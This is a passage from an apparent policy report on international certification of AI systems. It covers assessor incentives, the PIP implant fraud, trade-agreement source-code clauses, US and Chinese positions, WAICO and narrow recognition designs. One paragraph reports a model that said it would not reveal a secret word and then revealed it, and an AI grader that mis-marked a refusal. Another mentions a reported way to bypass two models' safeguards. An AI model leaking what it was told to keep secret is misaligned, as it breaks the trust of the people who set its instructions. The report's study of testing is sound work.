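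The AI Act needs fewer assessors than that comparison implies, because providers will assess most high-risk systems themselves and bodies that already certify medical devices can start on AI under transitional rules. The shortage will matter most for biometrics and for medical software, where the same small group of specialists has to judge both the medicine and the AI. Mutual recognition could help by letting European companies use assessors in other countries, but it could also lengthen the wait if those countries have even fewer assessors.

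### When the client pays the assessor

A provider that needs a notified body normally chooses one and pays its fee. An assessor known to be strict may lose customers to a more lenient competitor. The AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess and forbids them to offer those providers consultancy. These rules prevent an assessor from judging systems it advised on, but it still depends on its clients for income.

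Certification can fail to detect a manufacturer's use of materials not approved for medical use, as it did with PIP, a French maker of breast implants. The company filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them around the world, all while holding a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a large German notified body. Estimates of the number of women affected range from 300,000 to 400,000.

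TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's quality-management system and design documents, which described approved silicone. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so employees had time to hide the evidence. According to the EU Court of Justice in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. The purchase records could have shown that PIP was buying too little approved silicone for the implants it sold. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptured implants.

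The court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it was a victim of the deception, but a French appeal court found it negligent in 2021. The EU's 2017 medical devices law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples.

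In 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP's factory because the company was exporting a different, saltwater-filled implant to the United States. The agency found serious manufacturing faults and sent PIP a warning letter, but European sales continued for another ten years. Countries that accept each other's certificates need a system that sends such findings directly to the responsible assessor and requires a response.

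An AI company could deceive an assessor in much the same way, by submitting one version of its software and selling another. A regulator could check for this cheaply and without warning by buying the X-ray software as an ordinary customer and comparing it with the certified copy. False records about training data would be harder to discover. The PIP case is also a warning against relying on management certificates, such as those for ISO/IEC 42001, because PIP's procedures looked sound on paper while its product was dangerous.

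Changing how assessors are chosen and paid can make them more honest. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in a study of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories went on to reduce their pollution.

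The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which of them mattered most, and measuring smoke is simpler than assessing AI. But regulators could copy the whole arrangement. Providers of high-risk AI would pay into a fund, the regulator would assign an accredited assessor, and a second assessor would repeat a sample of the tests. The AI Act already does part of this. When the Commission's AI Office is responsible for an assessment, the Office assigns the work to a notified body, although the provider still pays.

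### Assessors in poorer countries

Countries without their own experts may have to accept certificates they cannot check. Kenya is the only African member of the institutes' network, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls Kenya's part in the ten-language exercise "extractive collaboration". Kenyan experts judged the answers in Kiswahili and wrote that part of the analysis. But they did not choose the models or define the measures, and the records do not show that they had a right to repeat the test.

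That label describes the exercise fairly but is a little harsh, since Singapore also did most of the work for richer members such as Canada and France. Kenya took a larger role in the later tests of AI agents, for which it wrote ten new fraud tasks and the software tools that went with them.

The Kenyan reviewers also found mistakes that outsiders would probably have missed. In one case, a model began its answer with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the AI marker recorded that it had not refused. In another, a model said it would not reveal a secret word and then revealed it. A European laboratory without Kiswahili speakers would not know that its results were wrong, even if it bought more computers.

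Small countries can share the more expensive parts of the certification system. Several southern African countries already share a single accreditation body, SADCAS, which could add AI specialists to serve them all. Testing need not be expensive for a narrow task. A Kenyan hospital could collect 500 of its own X-rays, have two doctors mark the tumours, and compare their marks with the output of a foreign company's software. The hospital would need access to the software before the government accepted the foreign certificate, and the right to publish its findings.

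## What legal and political obstacles stand in the way?

No international body can make a government accept a foreign certificate unless that government has agreed to. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading AI models, also want different things from international cooperation. The United States rejects what it calls global governance of AI, while China supports a role for the UN and has founded its own AI organisation, which has no stated role in certification. Trade agreements and security exemptions add legal complications, though better drafting can solve many of them.

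### Countries that do not ratify

A treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, and collecting enough ratifications to bring one into force can be very slow, even on an uncontroversial subject like fishing boat safety. Governments adopted a convention on this subject in 1977 and a revised version in 1993, but neither entered into force. A third treaty, adopted in 2012, needed ratification by 22 countries with a combined 3,600 large fishing vessels. It will take effect in 2027, 50 years after the first convention was adopted, according to South Atlantic News' *Global treaty on fishing vessel safety to enter into force in 2027* (2026). A lower threshold would have brought the rules into force sooner but covered fewer boats.

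Amendments can also leave a treaty's members following different versions. Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023) gives the example of the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, where Côte d'Ivoire had accepted an amendment and neighbouring Ghana had not. If the same happened to a treaty on X-ray software, one country might accept only certificates based on the new test and its neighbour only those based on the old one, so the software's maker would have to pay for both to sell in both countries.

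Governments can shorten the wait by applying a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, which some treaties allow, according to United Nations guidance on treaties. GATT, the main world trade agreement before the WTO, operated provisionally for 47 years. But governments applied much of GATT only as far as their existing laws allowed, and existing laws often stand in the way of coordinating certification. If a statute requires a medical regulator to rely on domestic assessors, the regulator cannot accept a foreign certificate until parliament changes it.

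A forum that includes every country also lets its least willing member hold down the standard. For example, ten countries might negotiate the minimum share of tumours that X-ray software must find. Two of them would accept a minimum as high as 95%, two would go to 92% and two to 90%. The other four would stop at 88%, 85%, 80% and 70%. If all ten had to agree, the minimum would be 70%. A two-thirds vote could set it at 88%, and the six most demanding countries could agree on 90% among themselves.

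Those six would have little use for a certificate that guaranteed only 70%. They would do better to exchange test results, as countries in the OECD's chemicals system do, and set their own minimums.

### Trade agreements that protect source code

Several trade agreements stop governments from demanding source code from foreign companies. Software companies wanted these clauses because a government that sees their code might pass it to a local competitor. But an assessor certifying an AI system may have a good reason to look at its code, and the agreements differ in how clearly they allow this.

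| Agreement | What it protects | Access for assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific partnership (CPTPP), Article 14.17 | Source code of "mass-market software", except software used for critical infrastructure | No specific exception |
| United States, Mexico and Canada, Article 19.16 | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Regulators and courts, in specific cases |
| EU and Britain, Article 207 | Source code | General exceptions apply to certification procedures |
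| EU and New Zealand, Article 12.11 | Source code | Conformity assessment bodies, before or after sale |

The North American clause bans demands for code "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of software. Mandatory certification fits that description well, since it makes a certificate a condition of sale. The exception lets a regulatory body see code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". A regulator that suspects a hiring tool of discriminating against women could clearly use this exception. It is less certain whether a private certifier counts as a regulatory body, or whether a routine check of every new product counts as a specific examination.

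The Trans-Pacific clause has no exception for regulators, although the agreement has general exceptions, such as one for measures necessary to protect health. Vietnam, a member of the agreement, can require certification for AI systems that its prime minister lists. If a Vietnamese certifier demanded the code of a Japanese hiring tool, Japan could object. Vietnam would then have to argue either that the tool is not mass-market software, a term the agreement does not define, or that a general exception covers the demand.

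The EU's agreement with New Zealand, in force since May 2024, avoids the problem. It preserves the right of conformity assessment bodies to access source code to check compliance with laws, including those on "non-discrimination and the prevention of bias", but requires them to protect the code from unauthorised disclosure. Governments negotiating an agreement on AI certificates could copy this wording. No worldwide clause needs amending, because the e-commerce text that about 80 WTO members settled on in July 2024 left out source code.

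In most cases an assessor can evaluate a system without its code. The program that trains a neural network may be identical for a fair hiring tool and an unfair one, because the difference lies in the training data and in the model's weights, the numbers the system learns. An assessor would learn more by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Reading the code is more useful when programmers have written part of the decision themselves, such as a rule that rejects anyone with a two-year gap in employment.

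Under the EU AI Act, a notified body can demand access to a trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. Public authorities can demand source code under similar conditions. It is unclear whether trade agreements protect a model's parameters. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps", which does not easily describe a list of several billion numbers.

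### Security exemptions

Governments keep military and intelligence systems out of nearly every agreement on AI. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence and does not require its parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

These exemptions do little direct harm to the certification of civilian products, but they can hide evidence of faults from certifiers. A company that sells facial recognition to an army and an airport still needs an EU assessment for the airport's version. If army testers discover that the system often confuses people in poor light, though, they may classify the result, and the notified body that certified the airport's version will never hear of it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November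 that "the line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). As more products serve both markets, more of the evidence about their faults may become secret.

Security concerns can also end recognition that already works. In May 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted to stop recognising test laboratories and certifiers controlled by governments it considers foreign adversaries, including China's. The FCC estimated that laboratories in China tested about three-quarters of the electronics sold in the United States. An American regulator that does not trust a state-controlled Chinese laboratory to measure a phone's radio signals is unlikely to trust it to examine medical AI. A recognition agreement can partly address this problem by setting ownership rules for assessors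 in advance, so that one government's distrust of particular laboratories does not end the whole agreement.

A more recent danger is that a government may cut off the model inside a certified product. On 12 June 2026 the United States imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the American company Anthropic, citing security concerns about a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide to comply, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. A hiring tool that depended on one of them would have stopped working that day in every country, even if it was certified. If its maker had switched to another model, the tool would probably have needed a new assessment.

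A recognition treaty is unlikely to stop a government from acting in what it sees as an emergency, but certifiers could still ask for a fallback. For example, the maker of the hiring tool might have a second model tested alongside the first. This would cost more, but the certificate would stay valid if either model became unavailable.

### What the United States opposes

American officials have repeatedly rejected global governance of AI, in almost the same words. The United States opposed it at the Security Council in September 2025, the day before the UN launched its Global Dialogue, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He added that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control",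 according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

He returned to the subject on 23 September 2026, at the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

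American votes have reflected the same position. The United States let the General Assembly adopt the terms of the UN's scientific panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. But when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel cannot even recommend policy, so a UN agency with power over certificates would presumably meet much stronger opposition.

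The American position also has a commercial side. In New Delhi, Kratsios urged other countries to build their own AI on American technology (New India Abroad, *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*, 2026). A country that did so would have a strong interest in American models remaining available, and less freedom to refuse one that failed its tests.

Yet the United States cooperates on technical rules when its own regulators stay in charge of the American market. It voted for the UN's technical rules on driverless cars in June 2026, it belongs to the network of government institutes that test AI models together, and it has agreed to negotiate with the EU on recognising cybersecurity assessments. The official US objection is to central control, which a system for sharing test results would not need.

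In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present. The US government concluded its 1998 agreement with the European Community as an executive agreement, which did not require a Senate vote. A modest agreement on test data could be concluded the same way, as long as it required no change in US law.

Foreign regulators would then have to work out which American agency to work with. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office that tests models, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. Executive Order 14409 gave the leading roles in its own voluntary scheme to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the two arrangements will be connected. The civilian office can discuss its methods with a medical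 regulator in Brazil, but an intelligence agency that runs classified tests can share very little.

### China and its new organisation

China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). It has also created a body over which it will have more influence, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

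WAICO's founding agreement gives it a role in standards but none in certification. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions. One is to align and coordinate members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to promote interoperability. Others include matching supply with demand among members, building their AI skills and encouraging open-source software. The list does not include testing products, approving assessors or recognising certificates.

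WAICO could still move in that direction. Its Council of member countries can set up subsidiary bodies, and one of these could write a shared test for X-ray software. The organisation may also earn revenue from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services. But coordinating standards does not oblige a member to admit a product that meets them. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might make binding rules without a further treaty, though he points to no article that clearly gives it this power over members' markets.

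The voting rules would make decisions fairly easy. The Council tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with two-thirds of all members required to attend. At least 20 of the original 29 signatories would have to attend, so 14 could carry a decision. Magliveras calculates 13, but two-thirds of 20 is slightly more than that. If only three countries had ratified, two would have to attend and both would have to agree. This rules out Magliveras's worry that one country could decide alone, but two would still be a very small group to speak for the world.

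The agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) needs three ratifications to enter into force. China was the first to ratify it, in November 2026, and the organisation had 38 founding members by then, according to Yicai's report of a foreign ministry briefing, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The ministry said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries.

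Experts at a forum summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that WAICO was more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, and that few African countries had joined. The second claim is doubtful, since MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East (2026), in *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, counts ten African countries among the original signatories, more than a third of the total.

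Some WAICO members matter a good deal for certification. Vietnam, whose AI law most resembles the EU's, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Brazil and South Africa, which participate fully in the OECD's chemicals system, signed earlier, as did Kenya, the only African country in the network of testing institutes. If WAICO promoted standards that conflicted with European ones, these countries might have to choose between them. They could avoid the choice by asking WAICO to build on ISO and IEC standards, since Chinese, American and European experts all help write them.

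### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of what the White House now calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue was to meet by November, but that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

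The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side explained how this would work. It is unclear whether any meetings of the dialogue had taken place by then.

The dialogue and the incident channel do not amount to certification, because they set no requirements for products, involve no assessors and do not oblige either country to accept the other's test results. The channel is also meant for emergencies between the two countries, which makes it unsuitable for reporting product faults such as X-ray software that has started to miss tumours.

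The talks could still help indirectly. If the two governments agreed on what counts as an AI incident, other countries might adopt the definition. Tanner and colleagues report that experts doubted the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on particular problems, such as incidents involving models that anyone can download.

### The companies' proposal at the G7

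At a lunch with heads of government at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. The Next Web's account relies on CNBC's anonymous sources. They said that Amodei wanted members to cooperate on access to the most advanced models and on a chip trade that excluded China, and that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing". The lunch produced no binding commitments.

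Hassabis called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, replied in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that governments should accept the offer, but that governments and civil society must help write the standards and companies must be required to follow them. Otherwise, he argues, companies would no longer have to deal with conflicting national rules, while the public would get only the appearance of accountability.

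Wheeler's models for enforcement are the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, and the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks. He wrongly says that G7 leaders created the Basel Committee after the 2008 financial crisis (central bankers founded it in 1974), but its later standards do support his point. They have no legal force of their own, and banks follow them because national regulators write them into binding rules. International AI standards could work the same way if the participating countries had regulators with the power to enforce them. The United States has bank regulators but no general AI regulator.

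The companies and Wheeler are also addressing subjects other than the certification of high-risk uses. The discussion at Évian was mainly about the most powerful models. Wheeler wants standards for how their makers behave in the market, including whether they give smaller developers fair access to models and computing power.

A standards body that excluded China would probably agree faster than a universal one, but it would push China and its partners towards setting their own standards. Participants in the forum that Tanner and colleagues describe feared a similar split between WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and minerals. Pax Silica had 24 signatories after a summit in June. At least one country, Kazakhstan, has declined to choose. It joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Countries that belong to both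 could insist on tests that both groups accept, and companies in Kazakhstan would have good commercial reasons to want them.

### Governments want capacity first

The consultations for the UN's Global Dialogue of July 2026 received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only kind of participant to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the computing power, data and trained people they need to use and develop AI.

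This difference in priorities is awkward for certification because governments do the negotiating. A country with few AI companies has no exports to certify. It might have to pay for a regulator and send its experts to meetings, and could see certification as a barrier that rich countries have placed before its future companies. If WAICO offers such a country training and computing power while a certification body offers mainly obligations, WAICO will be more attractive.

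But a ranking does not show how far apart the priorities are. A government that puts capacity first may put safety a close second, and the two can overlap. A Kenyan engineer who learns to test X-ray software for a Nairobi hospital adds to the country's skills and helps keep its patients safe. Negotiators could make this link explicit by paying for laboratories and training in the countries that join before asking them to accept foreign results. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI at the Dialogue, and part of any such money could go to testing.

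That would need continued support from the UN secretary-general, and António Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. In his November speech to the Security Council, he asked for common methods to evaluate and verify AI risks, and for a multilateral framework with credible and independent oversight. His successor may have other priorities, or may judge that American opposition makes the attempt pointless.

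### Which obstacles a narrower design avoids

Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2026), in *Moving beyond competition*, recommend international cooperation on one domain of AI at a time. They argue that this removes the need for a comprehensive agreement and raises fewer security concerns. A narrow certification agreement might involve five countries that already require outside assessment of medical software. They would accept each other's test results for one product, software that finds tumours in X-rays, but each would still decide what to allow on its own market.

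Such an agreement would avoid several of the obstacles. It would not have to wait for the least willing of more than 190 governments. It would leave each country's regulator in charge, so the American objection to central control would not apply. Assessors could test the software on images without seeing its source code, and few results would need to be secret because medical software has little military use. The five countries could belong to different political groups, because none of those groups forbids its members to share medical test results.

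The laws of the five countries could also remain different. The AI & Geopolitics Project's *Plural Pragmatism* (2026) argues that different rules can achieve similar outcomes. It gives the example of bias, which the EU tackles through legal requirements and Southeast Asian countries tackle through voluntary standards and notices to users. This may be true, but a regulator would need evidence of the outcomes before relying on the argument. For tumour-detection software, all five countries can get that evidence by counting the tumours the software missed.

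Getting consent remains an obstacle even with only five countries. Each country's medical regulator has to trust the foreign laboratories, and some may first need a change in the law. Sharing test results requires less than the failed medical annex of the 1998 EU–US agreement did, but regulators must still rely on work they did not supervise.

A narrow design also cannot stop a government from withdrawing recognition from a laboratory or blocking a model on security grounds. It does not relieve the shortage of experts either. In a poorer country, the same few people might have to run the hospital's software, advise the ministry and inspect the laboratory.

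Finally, the design avoids the dispute over discrimination only by excluding hiring tools, and the dispute would return if the five countries later added them.
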